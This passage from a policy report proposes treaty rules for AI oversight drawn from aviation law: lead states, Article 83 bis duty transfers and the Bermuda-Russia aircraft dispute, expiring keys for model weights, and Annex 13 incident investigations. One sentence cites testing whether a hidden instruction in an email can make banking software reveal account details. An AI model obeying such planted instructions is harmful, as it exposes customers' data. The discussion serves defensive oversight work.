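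The lead state should first be the one where the people who can change or withdraw the model work, which is close to the GDPR's test for a main establishment. The developer should have to prove where they work, for example by showing who can approve a release and who can authorise a copy of the weights. As with European banks, the legal entity that owns the model should also have to be incorporated in that state. If it were incorporated elsewhere, the developer could not get an approval that other parties had to recognise.

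For the company described at the start of this section, the United States would lead, since the company takes its main decisions there. The company would have to move the model from its Singapore entity to an American one. Britain would not lead merely because half the engineers were there.

The test will sometimes produce a tie, for example if executives in San Francisco and London each had the power to withdraw the model. The American and British governments could then have six weeks to agree on a lead. If they failed, a board of the treaty's parties, excluding the two claimants, would decide by majority vote. Nobody could approve a new model until there was a lead, so the company would have a good reason to keep its structure simple. If a model was already in use, the state hosting most of the computers that serve it could issue emergency orders in the meantime, because it can switch those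 computers off.

There may be no lead state, perhaps because the developer's state has not joined the treaty. Every state of use should then keep its full powers, as European data protection authorities do when a company has no EU establishment. These states would repeat some work, but that is better than waiting for a lead.

States that do not lead would need ways to deal with a bad lead:

| Problem | What the other states may do | Closest existing rule |
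|---|---|---|
| They disagree with a draft decision | Object within a fixed time, and take the dispute to the board if the lead rejects the objection | GDPR objections |
| The lead is late | Take provisional measures at home after a short deadline | EU rules applying from April 2027 |
| The danger is urgent | Suspend the model at home immediately | GDPR urgency procedure |
| The lead cannot supervise the whole company | Refuse or restrict the company's models | Basel's fourth standard |
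| The model has already caused damage | Claim full compensation from any responsible state, subject to a cap for hosts | Liability Convention |

The deadlines would have to be much shorter than in data protection. Two weeks for objections and 60 days for a draft decision seem feasible for a fault in a model already in use, though a small regulator might struggle to read a technical file in two weeks.

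If the people who control the model do move, the old state should remain the lead until the new one accepts the role in writing and shows that it has the staff for it. Existing orders should stay in force until the new lead replaces them, as with the Bell 206 helicopter. The old lead should also finish any investigation it has already opened, and the new lead should have to enforce the result. Under the EDPB's approach, open cases instead move with the company. Keeping them with the old lead would remove most of the benefit of moving to escape a fine, while still using the new state's power over the company.

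The old state could abuse this by keeping an investigation open to punish a company for leaving. A time limit of perhaps six months would reduce that risk. When it expired, the case and all the evidence would pass to the new lead. The treaty should also give the new lead explicit power over what the company did before it moved. Otherwise, the move could create the gap that the scholars saw in the OpenAI ruling.

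## Transferring duties between states by agreement

Even when it is clear which state owes a duty, that state may be badly placed to perform it. A small country might host a large data centre without employing anyone who can inspect its security. In aviation, Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention has addressed a similar mismatch since 1997 by letting the State of Registry transfer some of its duties for a particular aircraft to the State of the Operator.

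### Why aviation needed transfers

In the earlier airliner example, Singapore registers an aircraft that a Kenyan airline flies. Under the 1944 text, Singapore must oversee the aircraft's condition and license its pilots even if the aircraft is based in Nairobi for ten years. Kenyan inspectors could visit it every day, but Singapore, more than 7,000 km away, would still be responsible.

This mattered little in 1944, when airlines seldom leased aircraft. Leasing spread quickly from the mid-1960s, as von Erlach (1990) described in *Public Law Aspects of Lease, Charter and Interchange of Aircraft*. Guinness Peat Aviation, one of the two main leasing companies, had about 20 aircraft in 1983 and 165 by early 1989. Swissair leased two wide-body jets that stayed on the American register, so an FAA team had to enforce American airworthiness rules on them.

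A 1961 conference in Guadalajara asked ICAO to study the problem, but an ICAO subcommittee did not consider it urgent. By 1974 ICAO's Council had added a note to three annexes, urging states that could not properly oversee a leased aircraft to delegate the work to the State of the Operator. Singapore could then have asked Kenya to do the inspections, but Singapore would still have been responsible to every other country.

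ICAO's lawyers considered several stronger remedies. Singapore and Kenya could sign an ordinary treaty, but India would not have to accept it when the aircraft landed in Delhi. ICAO could add a standard to an annex, but states can opt out of such standards. Moving the aircraft to Kenya's register would solve the problem completely, but many countries refuse to register foreign-owned aircraft. The lawyers therefore recommended amending the Convention itself.

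The ICAO Assembly adopted Article 83 bis in 1980 with no votes against. The amendment needed 98 ratifications, two-thirds of the membership at the time. By August 1989 it had only 52, and even Ireland, home of the aircraft lessor Guinness Peat Aviation, had not ratified. It entered into force on 20 June 1997. Von Erlach attributed the delay mostly to low priority. Parliaments had more urgent business, some governments had no leased aircraft, and others probably feared that they would have to change their laws at once, although ratification only required them to recognise transfers between other states.

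In the presentation *Article 83 bis and the Registration of Aeronautical Agreements* (2026), ICAO legal officer Vaugeois counted 182 parties to Article 83 bis in February 2026, out of 193 ICAO members. The article took 17 years to enter into force, which is a good reason to include a transfer clause in an AI treaty from the start. A later amendment could easily take as long, even if nobody objected to it.

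### What can move and what cannot

Article 83 bis applies when an operator based in one state flies an aircraft registered in another under a lease, charter, interchange or similar arrangement. The State of Registry may then transfer all or part of its duties under four provisions of the Convention.

| Provision | Duty that can move |
|---|---|
| Article 12 | Making sure that the aircraft follows the rules of the air |
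| Article 30 | Licensing the aircraft's radio equipment and the people who operate it |
| Article 31 | Issuing or validating the certificate of airworthiness, and overseeing the aircraft's condition afterwards |
| Article 32(a) | Issuing or validating the licences of pilots and other crew |

Nothing else can be transferred under Article 83 bis. The aircraft stays on Singapore's register and keeps its Singaporean nationality. Brazil keeps its duties as State of Design and Mexico its duties as State of Manufacture. The drafters also left out Article 26, on accident investigations. France argued that Article 26 contained no duties of the kind states would transfer, and ICAO instead used Annex 13 to give the State of the Operator a role in the investigation.

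The receiving state must be the one where the operator has its principal place of business or, if it has none, its permanent residence. Singapore therefore cannot pay a third country with lenient inspectors to take the duties.

Joining Article 83 bis does not by itself transfer any duties. In *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis*, ICAO (2015) stressed that a duty stays with the State of Registry unless an agreement clearly reassigns it. If an agreement between Singapore and Kenya doesn't mention radio licences, Singapore, as the State of Registry, still has to issue them.

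### How an agreement works

Singapore should first check whether Kenya can perform the duties. The Bermuda Department of Civil Aviation (2014) told an ICAO conference that the State of Registry must first determine that the other state is "fully capable" of the functions it will receive. Both countries also need suitable laws. For instance, Kenyan law must give inspectors power over a foreign-registered aircraft, and Singaporean law must allow Singapore to accept the pilots' Kenyan licences.

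The agreement names the two states, the airline and the duties being transferred. It also sets out how long the transfer will last and how either state can end it. A list identifies each aircraft by registration and serial number. Bermuda keeps this list in a schedule to the agreement, and Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's *Process for Amendment to Schedule 1 of an Article 83 bis Agreement* (2021) explains that both states must sign the schedule. Airlines change their fleets often, so one state may be waiting for the other to reply to its request to remove an aircraft.

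Either state can register the agreement on ICAO's website, but the entry receives a registration number only after the other state approves it. ICAO has no legal authority to review the substance of these agreements, so a number proves that the agreement exists, but not that Kenya has enough inspectors.

Other parties must recognise the transfer once ICAO has registered and published the agreement, or once one of the two states has told them directly. States that have not ratified Article 83 bis do not have to recognise the transfer. ICAO publishes letters from some of these states explaining how they treat such aircraft in their airspace.

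The aircraft must also carry a certified copy of a summary of the agreement. An inspector in Delhi can then see, for example, that Kenya now oversees the aircraft's condition but Singapore still licenses the crew.

Transferring duties this way takes some effort, and ICAO recommends Article 83 bis mostly for long leases in which the airline supplies its own crew. A single-summer lease is usually too short to justify an agreement, unless it recurs every year.

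### Why it is a transfer

Under Article 83 bis, the State of Registry is no longer responsible for the duties it has transferred. If Singapore transfers responsibility for the airworthiness of an aircraft on its registry to Kenya, and Kenya fails to notice a cracked wing part, other countries must take that up with Kenya. If Singapore had only delegated the inspections, it would still be responsible for Kenya's mistake.

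States have not always distinguished transferring duties from delegating them. ICAO's register describes a 2002 agreement between Ireland and Russia, made under Article 83 bis, as a "Delegation Agreement" (*Aeronautical Agreement*, 2002). Vaugeois's advice on preparing for negotiations includes the reminder "Transfer not delegation".

After the transfer, the State of Registry still has responsibilities, which Vaugeois says include monitoring the other state's safety oversight. Kenya would have to report to Singapore and get its consent before delegating any of the work. These requirements are sensible because the duties return to Singapore when the agreement ends. But it is hard to say how much monitoring a state will do once it is no longer responsible for the result.

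### How many states use it

In March 2005, ICAO knew of 114 agreements in force, involving only 34 states. It called this far from satisfactory because many aircraft of all types were still under split oversight. By October 2015, it had registered 365 agreements in total, 23 of them that year. The 114 and 365 are not directly comparable because the 2015 total may include agreements that had ended.

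No reliable current count of Article 83 bis agreements seems to exist. ICAO's website had more than 5,500 registrations in February 2026, but these cover all kinds of aviation agreements. In 2015 about 6% of ICAO's registered agreements came under Article 83 bis, and most of the others dealt with traffic rights.

The number of agreements is also a poor guide to how many aircraft they cover. In 2014 Bermuda had three agreements, which covered 625 aircraft in Russia, six in Uzbekistan and two in Azerbaijan. Nearly 99% of these aircraft therefore depended on Bermuda's relations with one government.

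### Bermuda's aircraft in Russia

Bermuda, a British overseas territory with a large aircraft register, made an agreement with Russia in 1999. By early 2022, about 30 Russian airlines were flying more than 700 Bermuda-registered aircraft. Bermuda had transferred responsibility for crew licensing and the rules of the air to Russia but kept responsibility for airworthiness, FlightGlobal reported. The law firm Conyers says this division is attractive to the companies that own the aircraft. Other states were willing to transfer more. The title of the agreement between the aeronautical authorities of Austria and Russia specifically includes airworthiness.

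After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the European Union, the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the Russian aviation industry. The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's *The Provisional Suspension of Certificates of Airworthiness* (2022) describes the consequences. Airbus and Boeing could no longer send safety data to Russian airlines, suppliers could not sell them parts, and European maintenance companies could do little work on their aircraft. The sanctions also stopped Bermuda's inspections, and the British government advised that it was unsafe for inspectors to travel to Russia.

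Bermuda decided it could no longer be satisfied that the aircraft were airworthy. It suspended all their certificates from 23:59 UTC on 12 March, or on landing for any aircraft then in the air. It had already suspended some certificates from 2 March.

Three days later, Russia suspended the agreement. This returned crew licensing to Bermuda, which pointed out that Russian pilots' licences were no longer valid on those aircraft. The suspension changed little in practice because the aircraft were already legally grounded, but it shows that a receiving state can worsen its own airlines' legal position by suspending an agreement.

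Russia then put the aircraft on its own register. A decree of 19 March allowed this without proof that the previous state had removed them from its register, although under Article 18 of the Convention an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two states. ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022) quotes Russia's transport minister, who told parliament that Russia had moved almost 800 aircraft and that returning them would leave the country "without aviation".

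Russia also wanted Bermuda to remove the aircraft from its register, which would have ended the double registration. Bermuda said it would do so only if the owner asked. According to The Royal Gazette's *Bermuda, Russia in ‘tug of war’ over aircraft supervision* (2022), Russia argued that its own register allowed it to oversee the aircraft's condition. This made some practical sense, because only Russian inspectors could reach the aircraft. But the inspectors lacked the manufacturers' current safety data, and accepting the argument would have let any country gain authority over an aircraft by keeping it.

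### What ICAO and the courts did

On 18 March ICAO gave its members access to information about aircraft that might be flying abroad with suspended certificates. Ten days later, it asked Russia to explain how it made sure that other states had removed aircraft from their registers. Russia supplied no evidence that they had, and on 15 June ICAO issued a formal warning, known as a significant safety concern, to all members. That autumn the ICAO Assembly condemned Russia for breaking several articles of the Convention, including those on registration and airworthiness certificates (ICAO, *Resolution Adopted at the 41st Session of the Assembly*, 2023). Russia also lost its seat on ICAO's Council (Travel Weekly, *Russia loses spot on U.N. aviation group's governing council*).

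These measures restricted the aircraft abroad but did not ground them. China banned double-registered aircraft. AVweb's *ICAO Tells Russia To Stop Registering Foreign-Owned Airliners* gives this ban as the likely reason for Russia's request to Bermuda. Other countries were less strict. On 6 June 2022 Aeroflot flew an Airbus A330 from Sri Lanka to Moscow, three months after Bermuda suspended its certificate. Another Russian airline flew aircraft with suspended certificates to Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan.

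The owners turned to their insurers, and in June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on claims for 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the court found that the owners had lost them on 10 March 2022, when Russia banned their export. That was two days before Bermuda's general suspension. The judge attributed the loss to the Russian government rather than to the airlines' commercial decisions, so the insurers covering war risks had to pay.

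The largest claimant, AerCap, could recover just over $1 billion, about half of what it had sought under a broader part of its policy, according to Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling on Jets Lost* (2026). On 31 March 2026, the Court of Appeal allowed some insurers to challenge the ruling, including the finding that the aircraft were a total loss (7KBW, 2026). The ruling concerns insurance contracts and does not decide which country should oversee the aircraft.

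Most of the 147 aircraft were still carrying passengers in Russia in June 2025, according to 4 Pump Court (2025). Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026) reports that Russian airlines had 515 leased foreign aircraft in total when the war began. After seizures abroad, returns and purchases, 407 remained, and by 2025 the airlines had settled the owners' claims on 204 of them. In November 2026 Russia's transport ministry proposed letting airlines keep flying such aircraft until the end of 2028.

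### What Bermuda could still do

| What Bermuda could do in law | What it could not do in fact |
|---|---|
| Suspend the certificates of airworthiness | Stop the aircraft from flying inside Russia |
| Refuse to remove the aircraft from its register | Stop Russia from adding them to its own |
| Take back crew licensing when Russia suspended the agreement | Keep Russian pilots out of the cockpits |
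| Require inspections and maintenance records | Send inspectors, or give mechanics the parts and data they needed |
| Warn ICAO and other states | Make those states turn the aircraft away |

Bermuda's legal powers worked best outside Russia, where other governments could act on its warnings, and achieved very little inside it. Bermuda had kept the duty that failed, airworthiness, so the case is not really evidence against transfers. If Bermuda had transferred airworthiness too, Russian inspectors would at least have had legal responsibility for aircraft they could reach, though they would have lacked the same data. The owners would also have had less independent evidence of their aircraft's condition.

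Governments cut off safety data as part of their sanctions on Russia, and airline passengers were most exposed to the resulting danger. Withholding spare parts is an understandable sanction, since they keep an industry running. But a warning that a part may crack may save lives, and it does little for the industry's profits. An AI treaty should therefore exempt warnings about dangerous faults from sanctions, even if it allows states to withhold new models and chips.

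### Which AI duties could move

No treaty allows states to transfer AI oversight duties in this way. The proposals in the rest of this section are inferences from Article 83 bis and Bermuda's experience.

Suppose the American company in the running example moves its service from Ireland to Iceland, which has about 400,000 people. Iceland becomes the host state and has to check that nobody can steal the weights from the data centre, but it might have nobody who knows how to protect an AI model. The United States has such people and a strong reason to send them, because the weights are one of the American company's most valuable products. Iceland could transfer its inspections of that data centre to the United States.

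Suppose also that a Kenyan bank offers the Brazilian firm's software to its customers. Kenya is then a deployer's state and has a duty to test the product. Some tests are difficult, such as checking whether a hidden instruction in an email can make the software reveal account details. Kenya could transfer those tests to Britain, whose AI Security Institute has specialist staff. The United States would be a worse choice, because its testers might repeat any mistake they made when they approved the model, and its economy gains from the model's sales.

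| Duty | From | To | What the original state keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the security of a data centre | Host state | Developer's state, or the home state of the company that runs the centre | The power to enter the site and shut it down |
| Receiving and adding up reports of large training runs | Host state | Home state of the company that runs the centre | A copy of every report |
| Technical testing of a product | Deployer's state | A state with an approved testing institute, other than the developer's state | Tests in local languages, and the decision on whether to allow the product |

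The receiving state needs a reason to accept the duties. Kenya takes on duties under Article 83 bis because one of its airlines wants the aircraft, but Britain gains little from testing a Kenyan bank's software. Kenya could charge the software firm a fee and pass it to Britain. A group of African states could also transfer their testing duties together, so Britain would test the same product once for all of them.

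Several duties should never move:

- The developer's state should keep the duty to approve the model and order corrections, because no other government has the same power over the company. If the people who control the model move abroad, the rules for choosing a new lead state should apply instead.
- Every state should keep the power to suspend a product in its own territory. Kenya must be able to protect its bank customers even if Britain sees no problem.
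- A host state should keep the power to switch off the computers. It is the only government that can do so if the operator refuses to cooperate.
- Every state should keep the duty to warn others of a danger it knows about. If that duty could move, the state with the information might assume that another state had already sent the warning.

Incident investigations should also stay outside the transfer clause, as they do under Article 83 bis.

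### Draft terms for an AI transfer

In this draft, the original state is the one that owes the duty before the agreement.

1. A state may transfer a duty in the table above for a named data centre or product. Any duty that the agreement does not list stays where it was.
2. The receiving state must have legal authority over the developer or the data centre's operator. For product testing, it must instead have an institute that the treaty's auditors have approved.
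3. Before signing, the original state must examine the receiving state's laws, staff and budget, and publish its conclusions.
4. The original state must give the receiving state's inspectors the access they need, including entry to a data centre without notice.
5. Once the transfer takes effect, the receiving state alone is responsible for the duty. The original state remains responsible for any danger that it knew about and did not disclose.
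6. The transfer binds the other parties to the treaty only after the treaty's secretariat has published a summary of it.
7. The receiving state may not pass the duty to another state.
8. The agreement lasts for two years. The original state must repeat its examination before renewing it.
9. Either state may end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The duty returns immediately if the receiving state's inspectors or testers lose access for more than 14 days.
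10. The agreement must name a third state that will perform the duty if the original state cannot do so when it returns. If nobody is performing it, the operator must stop running the model at that site, or the deployer must withdraw the product.

The hardest choice is whether to relieve the original state of responsibility. Iceland might want a transfer mainly to avoid blame for a theft. Leaving both states responsible would discourage that, but each might then do less, hoping the other was doing more. A full transfer makes it clear which government other states should question. The exception for concealed dangers is meant to stop Iceland from handing over a data centre it already knows is insecure.

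The draft is stricter than Article 83 bis about who may object. ICAO cannot review an agreement, but an AI treaty's board should be able to reject a transfer if auditors have found the receiving state unable to carry out the duties. Otherwise two governments could satisfy every formal requirement and leave the weights unprotected. The board should have a short deadline, perhaps 30 days, so that it could not block a transfer by failing to respond.

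### Telling other states

Article 83 bis lets states notify only the countries concerned of a transfer agreement, which suits an aircraft with a few regular destinations. This would suit AI less well because people in nearly every country might use a model. Publishing the agreement would be simpler and would reach governments that did not know they were affected.

The published summary should name both states, the duty, the data centre or product, the dates and an official to contact. It should leave out details that would help a thief, such as the building's layout or guard shift times. The operator should keep a copy on site, just as an airliner carries one on board. If countries set up registers of AI models, the model's entry could link to the summary. A Kenyan official who suspected a leak from the Icelandic data centre could then see that the United States was responsible for its security.

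A state outside the treaty would not have to accept the transfer. It could still complain to Iceland about a theft, and Iceland could not answer that the duty now belonged to the United States. Iceland should therefore keep at least one official who understands what the American inspectors are doing.

### Making the return real

Bermuda regained its duty to license crews in March 2022 but could do almost nothing with it, because the aircraft and pilots were in Russia. If Iceland transferred its inspections to the United States, the data centre would still be on Icelandic soil, so Iceland could enter it as soon as the agreement ended. But Iceland would be short of the knowledge needed to inspect it, and the United States, like Bermuda, would have experts who could no longer get in.

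The two problems need different remedies. To help Iceland resume the work, the United States should send it copies of inspection reports, equipment lists and staff access records every month. Icelandic officials should join some inspections and carry out one themselves each year while American inspectors watch. Kenya should receive Britain's test questions and results, not just a certificate. These measures cost fairly little and would also reveal early whether the original state had lost the ability to do the job.

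The United States needs protection in case Iceland, or a less friendly host, expels the inspectors and keeps the computers. The company could help by encrypting the model's weights, so that the computers would need a digital key from a server in the United States to use them. Each key would expire after, say, seven days. If the host expelled the inspectors just after a renewal, the data centre could run the model for at most another week.

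A shorter period would give a hostile host less time but make the service more fragile. With a one-hour key, a network fault lasting slightly more than an hour could leave Kenyans unable to use their bank's software. Seven days seems a reasonable starting point for a friendly host, and one day for a host the developer's state trusts less.

The key would protect the model only if nobody at the data centre could copy the weights while the chips were using them. Confidential computing is supposed to prevent such copying by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the chip. But the technique needs more research, and a government that holds the chips can attack them for months with expensive equipment. So the inspectors should also fit seals that show whether anyone has opened a machine, and cameras that send pictures to both governments.

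Host states may object that these keys let the United States switch off their data centres. The objection is fair, although the United States can already order an American company to withdraw its model. The agreement could require the American government to warn the host before refusing a renewal, except in an emergency. It should also limit the keys to the weights of the American model, so that Iceland could keep using the computers for other work.

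### Weights cannot be repossessed

Critics of such a scheme could say that the comparison with aircraft fails where it matters most, because an owner can in principle fly an aircraft home, but nobody can prove that a host has deleted every copy of a model. The expiring key would not stop anyone from using a copy that had already been decrypted. Ending the agreement would return the duty to inspect the building without returning control of the model.

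Bermuda's experience weakens the contrast somewhat, because the owners could not recover most of their aircraft either. Three years after the date of loss set by the court, most of the 147 were still in Russia. Physical objects are easier to recover only when the government of the country they are in cooperates, or when they travel to a country whose government does.

In other ways, though, the loss of weights would be much worse. An aircraft wears out and needs parts that its manufacturer can withhold, while a copied model keeps working indefinitely on any suitable computers. Russia could not copy the 400 aircraft, but a host could copy one set of weights as often as it liked. Foreign inspectors can recognise a seized aircraft by its serial number, whereas a stolen model could serve users abroad under another name, and small changes to the weights would defeat a check of their digital fingerprint.

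Money is also a poorer remedy for AI than for aircraft. Insurance can compensate an aircraft's owner for nearly the whole loss. It could also compensate an AI company, but it would not help anyone later attacked with the company's model.

This is a strong argument against sending some models abroad, but a much weaker one against transferring oversight duties. The aircraft were in Russia because of leases, and the weights would be in Iceland because the company chose to run its service there. Refusing to let American inspectors take over the security checks would leave the weights in the same building with less protection.

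The developer's state should therefore make a separate decision before any weights leave the country. It should assume that the host might one day keep a copy, and consider whether other states could accept that. They probably could for an ordinary customer service model. If a model can find and exploit flaws in power grids, the company should keep the weights at home and let foreign customers use it over the internet. A request from Nairobi to Texas and back travels about 28,000 km, which takes light in optical fibre 0.14 seconds, so most users would hardly notice the delay. The host would lose investment and some independence, and many governments would resent that. But it could still run less dangerous models in its own territory, with foreign inspectors if it wanted them.

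## Investigating an incident that involves several states

If the banking software starts sending customers' money to thieves, no single government will hold all the evidence. The American company has the model and its test records, and the Irish data centre may have logs of the requests. The Brazilian firm knows what it allowed the model to do, and the Kenyan bank has the complaints. Aviation investigators face a similar problem after a crash, and Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets out how they share the work.

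### How Annex 13 divides an investigation

ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) gives the lead in an investigation to the State of Occurrence, the state where the accident happened. If the Kenyan airline's Singapore-registered aircraft crashed in India, India would lead. India's investigators must be independent of its aviation authority, because that authority's decisions may have contributed to the crash. India could delegate the investigation to another state but would keep its obligations under the annex.

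The investigation's sole aim is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Any court case must be separate, and the annex restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes. Witnesses may well stop talking if they expect investigators to pass their words to a prosecutor.

| State | Role | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| State of Occurrence | Protects the evidence, leads the investigation and writes the report | Notifies the other states with minimum delay; sends a preliminary report within 30 days; publishes the final report within 12 months if possible |
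| States of Registry, Operator, Design and Manufacture | Each may appoint a representative to take part in every aspect of the investigation | Supply relevant information as soon as possible; comment on the draft within 30 days, or 60 if they ask for more time |
| A state that supplies information, facilities or experts on request | May appoint a representative, though the lead can limit that person to the matter in question | The same period for comments |
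| A state whose citizens died or suffered serious injury | May send an expert to visit the scene, follow progress and receive the final report | No right to comment on the draft |
| A state that receives a safety recommendation | Must say what it will do, or why it will do nothing | 90 days |

The representatives can examine the wreckage, attend the reading of the flight recorders and join discussions of the causes. They can bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer, who know the aircraft best but have an interest in the outcome. Neither the representatives nor their advisers may reveal findings without the lead's consent.

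The lead must either include the substance of these states' comments in its report or, if those states wish, append the comments. IATA and IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the airlines' and pilots' associations, describes the appendix as the place for comments the lead does not accept. The lead can also recommend urgent safety measures at any stage, so a warning about a dangerous part doesn't have to wait a year for the final report.

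If India did nothing, Singapore could ask it to hand over the investigation, followed by Kenya, Brazil and Mexico in that order. If India didn't reply within 30 days, the state that asked should investigate with whatever information it has. This is only a recommendation, and it doesn't necessarily give that state access to the wreckage. For an accident on the high seas, the State of Registry leads the investigation.

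### The dispute over flight 302

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Ethiopia led the investigation because the crash happened there, and it was also the State of Registry and of the Operator. The United States took part as the State of Design and Manufacture. Ethiopia therefore had its national airline to protect, and the United States had Boeing and the regulator that had approved the plane.

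Ethiopia could not read the flight recorders itself, and within days it disagreed with the United States about who should. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wanted its own experts to read them, according to Dobush (2019), but Ethiopia preferred Britain because it feared undue American influence. Reuters' *France to analyze Ethiopian Airlines flight recorders* reported that Germany declined because it could not process the new type of recorder, and that France accepted. Under Annex 13, the state leading an investigation should consider a laboratory's capability, speed and location, but the annex doesn't mention whether the laboratory's government has a stake in the result.

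The French accident investigation agency, BEA, recovered the data and gave it to Ethiopia by 18 March. BEA's *Safety Investigation into Boeing 737 MAX 8 Accident* (2019) reported that Ethiopian, French and American investigators had all checked the extraction. They had also noticed clear similarities with the Lion Air crash. This part of the system worked well, because a state without the equipment got its data in eight days and neither side had to trust the other's laboratory.

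Ethiopia did not release the final report until 23 December 2022, 45 months after the crash, when the modified aircraft had been flying again for about two years. The inquiry was not supposed to apportion blame, but its head, according to Africanews (2022), blamed Boeing for failing to disclose problems with MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down.

The NTSB (2022) objected that the report paid too little attention to human factors, such as how the pilots responded. It had commented on a first draft in 2021, found the revised draft inadequate and sent longer comments. Ethiopia neither included nor appended the longer comments, and instead put a link to the earlier ones in the report. The NTSB then published its comments itself, which it called an "unusual step". It also complained that the final report differed significantly from the last draft it had seen. A month later, the NTSB (2023)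 published a second set of objections.

France's BEA raised similar objections in more detail. It did not deny that MCAS had played a part, but said that the pilots had made important mistakes before MCAS first activated. A faulty sensor had set off a stall warning just after take-off. The procedure was to switch off the automatic throttle, but the crew left it on at take-off power, and the aircraft eventually flew so fast that the controls became very hard to move. The captain also kept trying to engage the autopilot, contrary to the procedure. The first officer had flown only about 300 hours, and BEA regretted that Ethiopia had removed the parts of the cockpit transcript that showed his difficulties.

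BEA also criticised the airline for relying on a single electronic system to tell pilots about MCAS after the Lion Air crash. The airline could not check whether they had read or understood the information. This objection may be the most useful one for anyone designing a warning system. The American safety order reached Ethiopia, but investigators also need to find out whether the information reached the pilots and whether they understood it.

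France's agreement gives the American criticism some weight, because Airbus has its headquarters in France, which has much less reason than the United States to defend Boeing. The criticism suggests that the lead state's report was too lenient on its own airline. It doesn't rule out MCAS as a cause, since the Lion Air crew had also been unable to control it.

Annex 13 gave the other states a right to have their comments appended to the report but no way to enforce it. An AI treaty could fix this simply by having its secretariat publish the report with every objection attached, so that the lead state could not leave any out.

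### Finding the state of occurrence for an AI incident

An air crash usually happens in one country, so that country can lead the investigation. An AI model can give the same dangerous answer in Kenya, Portugal and Brazil within a minute, and its developer's engineers may be in a fourth country. A treaty on AI incidents would therefore need another way to choose which state leads.

The state where the first harm occurred could lead the investigation. However, investigators may not find the first case until months later, and the lead would then have to change. That state might also have suffered very little and have nobody qualified to investigate.

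The state that suffered the most harm would have a better reason to investigate thoroughly. But measuring the harm may take weeks, and the result depends on the measure used. Suppose 2,000 Kenyans lose $3 million in total and 500 Portuguese lose $5 million. Kenya has more victims but Portugal has the larger loss, so each could claim the lead or try to leave it to the other. If a model has users everywhere, the largest countries would also tend to be chosen simply because they have more people.

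The developer's state has neither problem, because everyone can know in advance which state it is. It can also order the company to hand over evidence. Similarly, under Annex 13, the State of Registry leads the investigation of an accident on the high seas, because no state's territory was involved. The drawback is that the developer's state may have to examine its own approval of the model. After the 737 MAX crashes, few people would have accepted a report on the plane's certification written by the FAA alone.

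The best solution is probably to separate securing the evidence from leading the inquiry. The following arrangement is an inference from Annex 13, and no treaty contains it:

1. The developer's state makes the company keep a copy of the exact version of the model, along with its logs and test records, from the day it learns of the incident. Host states and deployers' states do the same for evidence in their territory.
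2. If people in only one country have suffered harm, that country leads.
3. If several countries have victims, they have seven days to choose one of themselves, or an outside body such as Britain's AI Security Institute. If they can't agree, the treaty's board chooses.
4. The developer's state takes part fully but does not lead, unless all the victims are there.

The first step matters more than its aviation equivalent because an AI system, unlike an aircraft's wreckage, can be updated after the incident. A company could replace a faulty model overnight for good reasons and unintentionally make the fault impossible to reproduce.

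The lead would also need a right to see this evidence. The developer's state will worry about exposing secrets, so its officials could run the tests on the company's premises while the lead's investigators choose the questions and check the results. The three agencies jointly checked the extraction of flight 302's data in much the same way.

### Who must be told, and how fast

An investigation can't begin until some government learns of the incident. Current laws require companies to report some serious incidents, but mostly to their own regulators.

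| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice, for companies that signed its safety chapter | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
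| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The national authority where the incident occurred | 2 days for a widespread breach or disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

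Because of the postponement, the EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems will matter mainly from December 2027. The EU's code of practice has the most extensive follow-up requirements. The company must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

How each law defines a reportable incident matters more than its reporting deadline. California counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and New York largely follows California's law. If a company discovered a theft before anyone had misused the model, it might have to tell the EU within five days but not California or New York. Yet a warning would be most useful at that point, because other countries could still prepare.

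Suppose the banking software costs Kenyans $60 million. California's law would not require a report, because nobody has died or been injured and its definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion of property damage. The EU rules on general-purpose models do not clearly exclude harm outside Europe, so the American company might have to report the problem to the EU's AI Office, which could then be officially informed before the Kenyan government.

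None of these laws requires a regulator to send the report to a foreign government, apart from sharing within the EU. An EU national authority that receives a report about a high-risk system must immediately notify the European Commission. California may, but need not, pass reports to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Annex 13 requires the State of Occurrence to notify each state with a role, without waiting for missing details.

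### The alerts promised in Paris

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's text, states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories call rapid alerts "essential" and "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI, and earlier signs of serious harm. Companies could share it with governments or with one another, and governments could share it among themselves. But the signatories agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help, and the declaration doesn't name anyone to receive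 an alert or set a deadline for sending one. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the call was too weak, which seems fair.

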